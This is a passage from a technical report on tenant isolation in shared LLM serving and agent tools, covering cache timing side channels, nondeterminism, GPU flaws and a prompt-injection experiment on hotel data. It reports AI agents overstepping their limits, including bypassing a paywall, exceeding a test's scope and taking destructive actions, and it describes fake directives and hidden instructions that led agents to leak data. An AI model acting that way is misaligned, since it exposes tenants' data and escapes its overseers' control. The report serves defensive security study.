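Sun and Xiao measure accuracy as an "advantage", which is the chance of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the chance of answering "cached" when it isn't. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1. They replayed a public record of real Azure traffic on one server at up to half its capacity. For texts of 256 tokens or more, a single guess had an advantage of at least 0.98.

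This is a strong laboratory result, but an attacker would need a good idea of what to look for. If only one candidate text in 1,000 is in the cache, the measured error rates guarantee only a 14% chance that a positive answer is right. The method also needs a brief moment when few other requests arrive. With four servers and a router that ignored the cache, a single guess about a 1,024-token text had an advantage of at most 0.11, though such a router also loses much of the cache's benefit. Sun and Xiao did not test a commercial service or reconstruct any prompts.

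Even so, knowing that a text is in the cache can reveal what a private question was about. In another of their tests, a system answered questions by first looking up passages from 48 Wikipedia articles. Choosing among four candidate passages, an attacker who knew when the victim had asked a question identified the one the system had retrieved in 97% of cases on an idle server and 85% at half capacity, compared with 25% by chance.

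### What the defences leave open

The most direct defence is to give each tenant a separate cache. An operator can do this with a cache salt, a secret value that the server mixes into the label of a prompt's first block. Each block's label depends on the previous block's label, so requests with different salts never match.

Other proposals try to keep some sharing. SafeKV, from *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025), keeps new cache entries private until a detector classifies them as safe to share. CachePrune (2026) also shares only text it classifies as non-sensitive. CacheSolidarity, by Doudali and colleagues (2026), allows the first match between two tenants and then restricts further reuse of that text.

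| Defence | What other tenants can still learn | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A separate server for each tenant | Nothing through the cache | Another copy of the model for each tenant |
| A separate cache or secret salt for each tenant | Nothing through matching text, if the salts stay secret | All reuse between tenants |
| Sharing only text judged harmless | That someone used a shared template or document, and anything the detector misjudged | Some reuse; SafeKV reached up to 2.66 times the throughput of stricter isolation |
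| Restricting reuse after the first match | The first match, with an advantage of 0.98 | Later reuse of the same text |
| Holding back quick replies | Nearly everything, with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 | The users' gain in speed |
| Random delays | Little, if the delays are long enough to cut the advantage to 0.1 | An average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply |

The advantages in the table and the delays in its last row come from Sun and Xiao. They tested CacheSolidarity with its protection always on and after repairing a defect in the public code. The marks CacheSolidarity leaves on shared text were a second source of leakage, with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

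Small random delays give little protection. Addagada reported that random noise of 20 milliseconds stopped an attack in a simulation, but Sun and Xiao's method kept an advantage of about 0.99 against the same noise for openings of 1,024 tokens or more. *Mirage* (2026) objects to fixed delays because a server can hide cached replies completely only by holding them for about as long as the slowest uncached replies take.

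Researchers disagree about how much speed separate caches lose. According to *CachePrune*, ending the sharing between users removes most of the cache's benefit. Gu and colleagues expect separate caches to keep much of it, because different users seldom send prompts with long matching openings. The loss depends on the service. The coding company's customers share a long opening, but the server needs to process it only once for each customer to store a copy in that customer's cache. With Addagada's times, that adds about 117 milliseconds, or under 6 milliseconds per request if the bank sends 20 requests before the entry expires. A public chatbot whose users each ask one short question would lose nearly all the benefit.

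Separate copies also take up memory. Wu and colleagues give a figure of roughly one megabyte per token, so a 2,000-token opening needs about two gigabytes for each tenant, although many newer models need less.

Addagada proposes a compromise in which the salt applies only from the point where a prompt leaves the shared template. Addagada did not build the scheme, but estimated from the two response times that it would keep 93% of the benefit for a 2,000-token template with a short private ending, and 63% if the template is 1,500 tokens long. The scheme would still reveal that someone had recently used the template. That is harmless if every customer's requests begin with it, but less so if the template belongs to the bank's fraud team.

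Sun and Xiao prove that this trade-off is unavoidable, because any benefit a tenant can observe from other tenants' text also reveals information about that text. For a tenant within ordinary rate limits, the gain from text written by k other accounts is at most of order k times the leakage the provider allows. If the provider allows no leakage, only the provider can keep the savings. Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for each group of users who trust one another.

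### Where services draw the boundary

Commercial providers now generally keep customers' caches apart, while vLLM leaves the decision to whoever runs it.

| Service | Who shares a cache by default | How to separate tenants further |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One organisation, within a processing region | A different cache key for each customer |
| Anthropic's own API | One workspace | A workspace for each customer |
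| Azure OpenAI | One subscription | A subscription for each customer |
| vLLM | Everyone who uses the server | A secret salt, or a server for each tenant |

Microsoft states the Azure boundary in its documentation. OpenAI warns that a user of an application could submit candidate prompts and look for cache hits, and advises companies to use a separate key for each customer to help prevent this. Its API returns the number of tokens that came from the cache, so if an application shows this figure to its users, they can detect cache hits without measuring response times. On OpenAI's recent models, only prompt openings of at least 1,024 tokens can be cached, but entries last at least 30 minutes, or 12 hours if the company pays for it.

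None of these defaults separates the bank from the retailer, because both use the coding company's account. Sun and Xiao report that they and others have found production resellers that merge their clients' identities in this way. Only the coding company knows which requests belong to which customer, so it has to pass that information on as a key, a salt or a separate workspace.

A company that runs its own server has to turn on the separation itself. According to vLLM's *Security*, all requests can share cached text unless they carry a salt. The salt must be long, random and secret, because a tenant who guesses another's salt can use that tenant's cache. Even with a salt, requests go through the same scheduler and other caches, so vLLM warns that a salt is "not an isolation boundary" and recommends separate servers for tenants who need isolation.

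One of those other caches can leak content directly. vLLM lets a caller attach an identifier to an image or recording so that the server needn't examine the file each time. If two callers use the same identifier for different files, the server uses the first file for both. The retailer could then receive an answer about the bank's document. The vLLM project advises operators to use a gateway to keep each tenant's identifiers separate.

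The official record for the timing flaw, MITRE's *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025), rates its severity as low, at 2.6 out of 10, because the attack is difficult and its consequences are limited. The vLLM project cites research in which response times distinguished cached from uncached text almost perfectly for openings of only eight tokens, but even reliable detection usually tells an attacker only that somebody sent a known text. None of the studies described here reports an attack on real users. Studies of live services found missing boundaries, but prompts were recovered only in laboratory experiments.

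### How other requests change an answer

Batching can alter a tenant's results even when nothing leaks. The same prompt often produces different answers even at temperature zero, a setting that makes the model choose the most likely token every time and should therefore make its answers identical. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes sending one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers.

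The cause is rounding. Computers store most fractions approximately, so the order of an addition can affect the result. In standard computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A GPU splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. If two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text after that point may differ. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the server, so heavy use by the retailer can change the bank's answer.

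Other users' text does not enter the answer this way. In an ordinary model, the GPU calculates each request's tokens separately, and only the grouping of the sums changes. However, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that batch size and the number and type of GPUs changed one reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9%. Reasoning models are especially sensitive because they write long chains of intermediate steps, and an early difference can change all the steps that follow.

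Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the GPU routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. A test that took 26 seconds on standard vLLM took 42 seconds with the new routines, about 60% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on this work and reduced the average slowdown to about 34%.

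For a company that wants to separate tenants, this fix is useful mainly for testing. Without it, a security test that passes on a quiet server may fail on a busy one, and engineers may be unable to reproduce an agent's mistake. The fix doesn't make an agent predictable in other ways, since a small change in the prompt can still change which tool it chooses.

### Competition inside mixture-of-experts models

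In a mixture-of-experts model, other users' text can have a more direct effect. Some of the model's layers contain many separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Most of the model's parameters therefore stay unused for any given token, which reduces the compute needed to run it.

Some designs limit how many tokens an expert can process from each batch. If the router would send 130 tokens to an expert that can take 100, the other 30 skip that expert or go elsewhere, which changes their results. If the retailer's tokens fill the expert's capacity, the bank's tokens may be among those left out. In expert-choice routing, each expert takes its highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch, so one user's tokens can displace another's.

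This competition can expose a prompt. According to Sun and Xiao, Yona and colleagues published an attack in 2024 that could read a victim's prompt from a model with expert-choice routing. The attacker needed full knowledge of the model and control over the batch containing the victim's request, which a normal customer of a commercial service does not have. The attack therefore shows that prompts can leak this way, but provides little evidence about the risk to the bank.

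An operator can keep answers from changing by letting every expert process all the tokens it receives, but the competition then affects speed because popular experts take longer. Sun and Xiao's proofs do not cover mixture-of-experts models because the content of a request can influence how long a step takes. Their cache attack still worked on one such model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with an advantage of 0.95 to 1.00 at up to half capacity.

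### GPU memory and containers

Failures below the serving program can expose much more than whether a prompt exists. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs did not clear a small area of fast memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left there. The same kind of contamination occurs on a reused runner. In a demonstration, the researchers reconstructed the answers a language model gave to another user of the same machine. They did not find the flaw in Nvidia's GPUs. The manufacturers of the affected GPUs released fixes for some devices.

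Nvidia's Container Toolkit, the software that connects containers to its GPUs, has extensive privileges on the host machine. Another security company, Wiz, found a flaw in the toolkit that let a malicious container image take over the host. Nvidia issued a fix in September 2024, but it was incomplete, and a second fix followed in February 2025. In July 2025 Wiz disclosed a separate flaw with a similar effect, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, which Nvidia fixed in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit.

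These flaws mattered most to cloud services that run customers' own containers on shared GPU machines, where an attacker could have reached other customers' data and models. A customer who can only send prompts cannot supply a container image. The coding company can keep customers' containers off the machines that run its model by running its agents' jobs on separate machines.

In July 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that a program could flip bits in another user's model on the same Nvidia A6000 GPU by repeatedly accessing nearby memory cells. A single flipped bit reduced one image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Error-correcting memory, which Nvidia recommends turning on, can correct such single-bit errors but slows some workloads by up to 10%.

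An operator's settings can also leave a shared server exposed. The vLLM project warns that its API key protects only some of the server's functions. Depending on the configuration, anyone who can reach the unprotected functions may be able to pause the model for all tenants or change its parameters. The project recommends a gateway that allows only the functions users need.

Large models often run across several machines. When vLLM manages these machines through Ray, a system for distributing work, it treats them all as fully trusted. By default, it copies nearly all of the main machine's environment variables to the others, including any credentials. Code that breaks out of a container on one of these machines may therefore be able to read credentials for services unrelated to the model.

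## Why unpredictable agents defeat ordinary tenant checks

On a shared model server, one tenant can usually learn only that another tenant sent a certain text, while a tool that reads a shared database can return the other tenant's records. Most such tools have a check to prevent this, but an agent can read the wrong tenant's data even when the check works as intended.

### The usual check and its hidden premise

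The caller names a tenant in a request parameter, such as a customer number, and the service confirms that the caller has a right to that tenant's data. Baig and colleagues call this "parameter-mediated authorization".

At the coding company, a support engineer might look after 40 customers, including the bank and the retailer. When the engineer opens the bank's page, an ordinary support program copies the bank's number from that page into every request. The service checks only that the engineer may see the bank's data. It doesn't need to check that the engineer is working on the bank's problem, because the program's code already ensures that each request is for the customer whose page is open.

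Programmers rarely state this premise, and it fails for an agent because the model writes the customer number itself. If a stranger's support ticket leads the agent to enter the retailer's number, the service confirms that the engineer may see the retailer's data and returns it, without anyone having stolen a password or exploited a software flaw.

Baig and colleagues express the consequence as a formula. Let E(p) be the entitlement of user p, meaning all the tenants that p is allowed to reach, and let Rows(t) be the records of tenant t. One successful injection can then reach

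Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), taken over every tenant t in E(p).

For the support engineer, the formula gives the records of 40 customers instead of one. For a user with a single tenant, it gives only that tenant's records, so the problem disappears. In the hotel-management system that Baig and colleagues studied, most users had small entitlements, but companies that run many hotels had much larger ones.

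The formula gives an upper limit, since a tool may return only a few rows at a time or leave out sensitive tables. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent's "reachable surface" (everything it can read or do) from its "effective blast radius" (the harm still possible once controls are in force). The usual tenant check does not shrink the effective blast radius below the reachable surface, because it allows every request within the entitlement.

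### The confused deputy and the stochastic deputy

Security engineers have known a simpler version of this problem for decades. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from the 1970s about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that turned users' code into something the machine could run, had permission to write in its own folder, where it saved usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same folder. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

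Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, with no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass on.

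Baig and colleagues call an agent a stochastic deputy when it meets three conditions:

- **Delegated authority.** The agent has authority over more than the current request needs, and it selects which part to use.
- **Non-deterministic selection.** Nothing guarantees that the selection is correct, and the same input may lead to different selections.
- **Channel confusion.** Instructions and data arrive through one channel, so anyone who can place text where the agent reads can compete with the user's instructions.

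A backup program may have more authority than any agent, but its code determines what it reads. Without tools, a chatbot has no authority for an attacker to misuse, even though it receives instructions and data through the same channel. Operators can't currently give a language model a separate channel for instructions or guarantee that it will choose correctly, so authority is the condition they can change.

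An agent would be unsafe even if it always gave the same answer to the same prompt, because nobody could predict its answer to a prompt that no one had tried. Chance, which the word "stochastic" emphasizes, accounts for only part of an agent's variation. It includes the effects of other users' requests on a shared model server.

Hardy's compiler could be fixed because its programmers could write code that stated the right authority every time. A developer can instruct a model to do the same, but that instruction is just more text in the same context as the attacker's. David C therefore describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. David C also quotes a simple rule from an online discussion, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule,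 an agent reading a ticket from the retailer would have only the retailer's rights, even if it had been started by a support engineer who serves 40 customers.

### An experiment with 373 trials

In September 2026 Baig and colleagues reported an experiment on how much tool design matters. They gave agents a hotel-management task and a tool that retrieved reservations. The test user was authorized to access data from three hotels and was working in one of them. They compared three versions of this set-up.

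| Version | What the agent could request | What limited the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant parameter | Reservations for any hotel it named | The server checked the user's entitlement |
| Parameter and prompt rule | The same | The same check, plus a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data |
| No parameter | Reservations, with no way to name a hotel | The server took the hotel from the user's session |

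Each agent received one of four kinds of request: an ordinary task that served as a control, a plausible business request in the user's message for another hotel's figures, a fake directive styled as a privileged system message, or an instruction hidden in a guest's note that the tool returned. A trial counted as a leak if any result included another hotel's records. The team checked this in the server's log because an agent's account of its actions may be wrong.

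The experiment covered eight model configurations from five providers. The plausible request gave the clearest comparison between the three versions. The last column counts only requests that went through the tool.

| Model | Leaks with tenant parameter | Leaks with prompt rule | Calls naming another hotel that the server accepted, with no parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 in 13 trials |
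| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | Not tested | 0 in 13 trials |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | Not tested | 0 in 13 trials |
| Two small open models | 2 of 2 | Not tested | 0 in 2 trials |
| Three versions of GPT-5.6 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 in 15 trials |
| All | 26 of 41 | 0 of 33 | 0 in 56 trials |

With the tenant parameter, agents tried to read another hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials, and the server returned it all 26 times. Without the parameter, 12 of 56 trials still leaked data because the test stored the user's scope where some agents could change it. A signed credential would prevent such changes.

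The user had a right to all three hotels' data, so a correct entitlement check had to approve every request, which helps explain the figure of 26 out of 26. An honest manager might send the same words on another day and expect an answer. Whether the user should have received the data in that session depends on the session's purpose, which the server had not recorded. Some agents noticed the problem but did not resolve it. One asked the user to confirm that they had clearance, but gave them the other hotel's figures in the same reply.

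The rate at which agents made the request at all is more informative. It was 63%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 76%, but it depends on the mix of models. Agents made the request in every trial except those with GPT-5.6, where none did.

The prompt rule clearly changed Claude's behavior, from 18 leaks in 18 trials to none in 18. The GPT-5.6 models had already refused without the rule, so their 15 clean trials don't measure its effect. No trial tested the rule with GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini, the two larger models that most readily followed planted instructions. The combined result of 0 leaks in 33 trials therefore doesn't show that such a rule would protect a service that used them. OpenAI's guide similarly calls instructions alone "a weak defense" in its example of a coding agent that reads a malicious repository.

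### Differences between models

The models responded quite differently to the fake directives and hidden instructions. The counts below come only from trials with a tenant parameter and no prompt rule. Without the parameter, the server would have refused the request whatever the model did, so a count of zero would not have shown that the model resisted.

| Model | Leaks after a fake directive | Leaks after an instruction in a guest's note |
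|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Three versions of GPT-5.6 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

A model can resist one kind of attack and have no resistance to another. GPT-5.4 mini always obeyed the fake directive but never the guest's note. Claude ignored both but complied with the plausible request every time. A company that tested Claude only with obvious attacks would have concluded that it kept hotels apart very well.

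Larger models weren't consistently safer either. Llama 3.2, one of the two smallest, followed neither instruction, but in one of its trials it made no tool call. Baig and colleagues suspect it may not have understood the planted text.

Their results come from one research team and one commercial system, and three of the four authors work for the company that runs it. Many of the groups are tiny, and two trials provide almost no evidence about a model. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini also connected through a command line, while the GPT-5.6 models used MCP. The server made the same decision over both connections in all 27 combinations of tool, version and hotel that the team compared, but the connection could still have affected how the models behaved. Newer models have since overtaken all eight configurations.

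These limits affect the percentages much more than the comparison between tool designs. If a tool accepts any tenant the user is entitled to access, an agent's wrong choice of tenant will succeed on any system. Each operator would have to measure how often agents choose wrongly on its own service.

### Wrong choices without an attacker

An agent can go beyond its task even if nobody has planted instructions for it to follow. OpenAI's guide describes an invoice-processing agent that notices the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent may try to renew it to keep the invoices moving. Its credential permits the payment, and the vendor and amount may both be acceptable, but nobody authorised the agent to sign a new contract.

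Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should have stopped, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* reports that Claude requested a token to query a dashboard of vote counts normally available only for a fee. Anthropic says these actions had minimal impact, and none of them is a reported leak between tenants. They are still evidence that an agent may assume it is allowed to use any access it can get. A support agent trying to be helpful might search the retailer's records for a similar fault if it finds no answer in the bank's.

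### What a clean test can show

A company might respond by testing its agent many times and releasing it only if it never picks the wrong tenant. Such a test puts a limit on the failure rate, and the limit is easy to calculate. If an agent fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, then the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

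p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Trials with no failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Expected disclosures in 10,000 requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 33 | 8.7% | About 870 |
| 100 | 3% | About 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1 |

Baig and colleagues use a slightly more cautious method and give a limit of about 10% for the 33 clean trials with the prompt rule. Only Claude needed the rule, and the formula gives a limit of 15% for its 18 trials alone.

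Even a failure rate of 0.1% is high for a busy service. Over 10,000 requests it produces an average of 10 disclosures, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. Yet a team that tested the same agent 1,000 times would have a 37% chance of seeing no failure. It would need about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Small tests can also miss failures that are far more common. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations.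 At that rate, about 21%, a tester would have seen nothing wrong 31% of the time after five runs and about 10% of the time after ten. The rate is weak evidence about ordinary agents, which are not told to break into systems.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is often the weakest part of the argument. In the hotel experiment, most models either always followed a given kind of request or never did. Running the same text another thousand times on GPT-5.4 mini would have given a very precise estimate for that text, but no estimate for different wording. An attacker can keep changing the wording until something works, so 1,000 trials with different texts are much more useful than 1,000 repetitions of one, although no finite set covers everything a stranger might write.

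### When a different model answers

A test result applies only to the model tested. Baig and colleagues' conclusions changed as they added models. Their first trials, with Claude alone, suggested that models resisted blatant attacks well. Trials with GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini then suggested the opposite, and trials with the GPT-5.6 models reversed the result for OpenAI. After a fake directive, GPT-5.4 mini leaked in all 18 trials and the GPT-5.6 models leaked in none of 15. Some of that difference may be due to model size or to the different connections. Either way, a company could have gained this protection by switching from GPT-5.4 mini to GPT-5.6, or lost it by switching back, perhaps to save money, without changing its own code.

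Companies that use a model gateway may switch models many times a day, because the gateway can send requests to a second provider when the first is unavailable. In a made-up example, the coding company's main model picks the wrong tenant in 0.01% of requests and its backup model in 10%. If the backup handles 5% of 10,000 requests, the main model causes about one disclosure and the backup causes 50, which a test of the main model alone would miss.

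Providers also route requests themselves. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it redirected some requests about cybersecurity and biology to a less powerful model and showed users a notice (Fortune, 2026). A developer at the bank who asked for help with a security flaw could therefore have received an answer from a model that the coding company had never tested. Another safeguard, which Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, weakened some of Fable 5's answers without any notice. Anthropic apologized and called the invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" (Willison, 2026). Nobody has reported that either measure made a model more likely to mix up tenants, but testers can't rule that out for a configuration they don't know about.

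Operators can reduce this problem by fixing the model version where the provider allows it, testing every model that the gateway may use, and recording which model answered each request. But testing eight models with 3,000 trials each would take 24,000 trials, and a new version of any model would make its 3,000 trials out of date. Changes to the agent's instructions or tools can also alter its choices, so operators would have to repeat the tests after those changes.

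### Better models and injection detectors

One reasonable reply is that no security measure is perfect and a low enough failure rate is good enough. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a total failure rate of 0.8% for the model on one test, compared with 25% for the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions (1 in 10,000).

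Detectors can lower the rate further. If a model follows one planted instruction in ten and a detector misses one in 100, one in 1,000 will succeed, provided the two failures are independent. For 10,000 planted instructions, that means 10 disclosures instead of 1,000. The rate over all traffic would be lower still, because most requests contain no planted text. Baig and colleagues recommend detection alongside their own design.

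However, the two failures probably aren't independent, because an attacker can look for wording that gets past both the detector and the model. David C warns particularly against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can rephrase the same instruction in endless ways. An attacker usually has to refine an attack over several attempts, though, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal it before it succeeds.

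A low average can also hide conditions in which a model misbehaves much more often. In another test in the same notes, testers wrote the beginning of the model's answer, a technique called prefilling. Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 18% to 25% of these cases. That was below the 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6, but far above what Mythos Preview's average in monitored use would suggest. An attacker who controls part of the context will try to create unusual conditions like these.

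Detectors are least useful against the plausible request because it contains no suspicious text. In the hotel experiment, it led to 26 leaks when the tool had a tenant parameter and the agent had no prompt rule. An honest manager could have written the same request, so whether to answer depends on the user's authority in that session, which the wording doesn't reveal. A better model might ask the user more often, but the reply would only be more text in the context and wouldn't prove that authority.

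Many agents still depend on the model's judgement. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) examined four popular frameworks for building agents and found that three had no built-in way to confine an agent, while the fourth had only a partial one. The paper proposes testing every deployment by asking whether its protection would hold if an attacker controlled the model. Neither a prompt rule nor a model's good record passes that test. An entitlement check does, but only for tenants whose data the user is not entitled to access.

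### Taking the choice away from the model

Baig and colleagues recommend removing the tenant from the tool's parameters. Their reservations tool accepts a status, a starting date and a maximum number of results, but no hotel. The server reads the permitted hotels from a signed credential, and a gateway in front of the server discards any identity that the caller adds to the request. The agent can't alter the credential without invalidating the signature. This is close to Hardy's capability, since the agent no longer supplies a name for the server to check.

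The credential now identifies the tenant, as the parameter used to, so the code that reads it has to be right. The team found that its own code accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic or Devanagari, so two group names that looked different to an administrator could refer to the same tenant. After fixing this, the team sent the live server seven requests with missing, altered or otherwise invalid credentials, and it refused them all. The team didn't run the matching test with a valid credential, so these results show only that the server rejects invalid ones.

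Removing the parameter doesn't by itself confine an agent to one tenant. If the support engineer's credential lists all 40 customers, the server may still return records from any of them. Baig and colleagues' formal goal is only to keep reads within what the user is entitled to see. For a tool that must work on one tenant at a time, their design lets the agent pick from a list of the user's tenants, and the server checks the choice. This protects the data of tenants outside the list, but the model is again choosing among the 40 customers.

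To protect the retailer while the engineer works on the bank's ticket, the credential has to cover only the bank, and something other than the model has to select the bank. When the engineer opens the bank's page, the support program can do this by requesting a credential for that session only. An injection can then reach only the bank's records, even if the engineer may see other tenants' records, and the agent cannot choose the wrong customer by mistake.

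This makes some legitimate work slower. An engineer who wants to compare the same fault at the bank and the retailer has to open a session that covers both, and a planted instruction could reach both during that session. OpenAI's guide similarly says that sensitive actions should require a new grant or stronger approval instead of silently extending what the agent can reach. The person who grants the extension also needs to see which tenants it adds, in a window that the agent can't write to.

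Baig and colleagues have no machine-checked proof of the guarantee, and their argument assumes that administrators assign entitlements correctly and that every route to the data goes through the same controls. One tool that queries the database without the tenant filter would break the guarantee, so the filter needs to sit below the tools, where programmers can't leave it out when they write a new tool.

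## Keeping tenants' records apart in databases, search indexes and memory

Most shared databases label each row with its tenant's number, and every query needs a filter, such as "tenant = 7", to leave out other tenants' rows. A service with 30 tools and 30 tables has up to 900 places where a programmer could forget the filter. Baig and colleagues point out that forgetting it causes no error, because the tool still works but returns other tenants' rows as well. An operator can instead apply the filter below the tools, either in the database engine or in a single application module.

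### When code goes around the filter

Some database engines can add the filter themselves through a feature called row-level security. An administrator attaches a rule to a table, and the engine applies it to every query on that table. PostgreSQL and SQL Server have this feature, but MySQL does not. Baig and colleagues studied a hotel-management system that runs on MySQL, and they built a substitute from views, which are saved queries that a program can read as if they were tables. Each view returns only the rows of the tenants in the session's scope, and the application's database account can read the views but not the tables behind them.

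The alternative is an application module that generates every query and always includes the tenant filter. Baig and colleagues built one that rejects handwritten queries and has no setting to turn the filter off.

If a developer at the coding company writes a script for a monthly report and connects it directly to the database with the application's account, the records the script can read depend on where the tenant filter is.

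| | Filter in the engine | Filter in the application |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer forgets the filter in a new tool | The engine applies it anyway | The module adds it or rejects the query |
| A script connects to the database directly | The script gets an error or only the permitted rows | The script can read every tenant's rows |
| Installation | Changes to the production database | Changes to the application only |

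The database engine's filter also has weak points. In PostgreSQL, administrators and normally a table's owner are exempt from the rules, so the application has to use a different account. The MySQL substitute keeps the scope in a variable that the application's account can change, so an attacker who injects a command into that connection could widen the scope.

Baig and colleagues used only the application's filter in production, because changing the production database required separate approval. They saw the database engine refuse a direct query, but only on a local copy. They also analyzed the server's code automatically and found that every tool that reads the database goes through the module. The next code change could let a tool bypass it, so the analysis has to run continuously.

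A filter can also hide too much. In one large table, more than three quarters of the rows had no tenant number, so either kind of filter would hide them from everyone. This is safe, but an agent that adds up such a table will report far too low a total, and the user will get no warning.

### A join with one filter missing

Queries often join two tables, and a filter on the first does not restrict the second. Suppose two hotels, North and South, share a reservations table and a guests table. A guest who once stayed at South books a room at North, and the system links the new reservation to the guest record that South created. An agent working for North then asks for North's reservations with each guest's name and phone number.

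| Reservation | Guest record | Result with a filter on reservations only | Result with a filter on both tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at North | Created by North | Reservation and guest details | Reservation and guest details |
| 2, at North | Created by South | Reservation and the details from South's record | Reservation without guest details |
| 3, at South | Created by South | Nothing | Nothing |

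With only one filter, every row returned is a North reservation, so a test that checks only the reservation's hotel will pass. The second filter belongs in the condition that links the tables. If the programmer applies it to the finished result instead, reservation 2 disappears, and North's staff won't know to expect that guest.

Baig and colleagues checked how often this happens in their production database. About two fifths of the relationships between tables crossed from one tenant to another at least once. In the worst case, 15.72% of rows crossed, and every crossing record they inspected held a name and a phone number. No data leaked, because they counted the crossings without running the unfiltered join. The figure measures what a careless query would expose. The second hotel would already know some of these details because it had taken the guest's booking.

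Another relationship from the same table crossed tenants in only 0.0014% of rows. Programmers therefore can't judge the risk from table names and have to count the rows that cross. The team's module now requires them to declare each join and automatically adds the tenant condition for the second table.

### Why several tenants can defeat an index

An index is a sorted list that lets the engine find rows without reading the whole table. If a session covers one tenant, the engine looks up that tenant's number and reads only the matching rows. If a user has access to several tenants, the engine receives the list of their numbers as a single value, such as "[7, 12, 31]". The obvious check, a function that tests whether a row's tenant is on the list, makes the engine read the whole index, because the index is sorted by tenant number, not by the function's result.

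Baig and colleagues timed several ways to write the filter for a user with three tenants. The slowest function took 5,781 milliseconds. Putting the list of tenants in a small temporary table and joining it to the main table took 101 milliseconds, 57 times faster, because the database engine could look up each tenant in the index. Writing the three tenant numbers directly into the query took 81 milliseconds, but this requires the application to assemble the filter, which filtering in the engine is meant to avoid. On about a fifth of the tables, no method helped because the tenant column had no index.

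The production module writes the numbers into the query. The team compared the speed of this method with that of the temporary-table method, which the views would use.

| Tenants in the entitlement | Production module | Temporary-table method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,378 ms | 186 ms |
| 3 | 444 ms | 383 ms |
| 10 | 1,065 ms | 892 ms |
| 15 | 10,005 ms | Not measured |
| 20 | 10,117 ms | 1,549 ms |
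| 30 | 10,819 ms | Not measured |

When the list reached somewhere between 10 and 15 tenants, the engine switched from the tenant index to one that sorts rows by whether they have been deleted. Beyond that point, it did about the same large amount of work regardless of the number of tenants. No index covered both the tenant and the deletion marker. Adding one should remove most of the delay, but the team couldn't test this because they had only a read-only copy of the database.

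The threshold depends on this database's tables and indexes, so another system might have a different one or none. Here, an agent working for a support engineer with 40 customers would wait about ten seconds for each such query. Restricting the session to the customer whose ticket is open would avoid the long list, but the production module was slow even for a single tenant because the engine combined two indexes.

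### Connections that keep the last tenant's scope

A service can save time by reusing a pool of open database connections instead of opening a new one for each request, but a connection keeps its tenant scope after a request ends. If the bank's request sets the scope to the bank, and the retailer's request then reuses that connection without setting its own scope, the retailer gets the bank's rows, even though every query is correct and the audit log shows nothing wrong.

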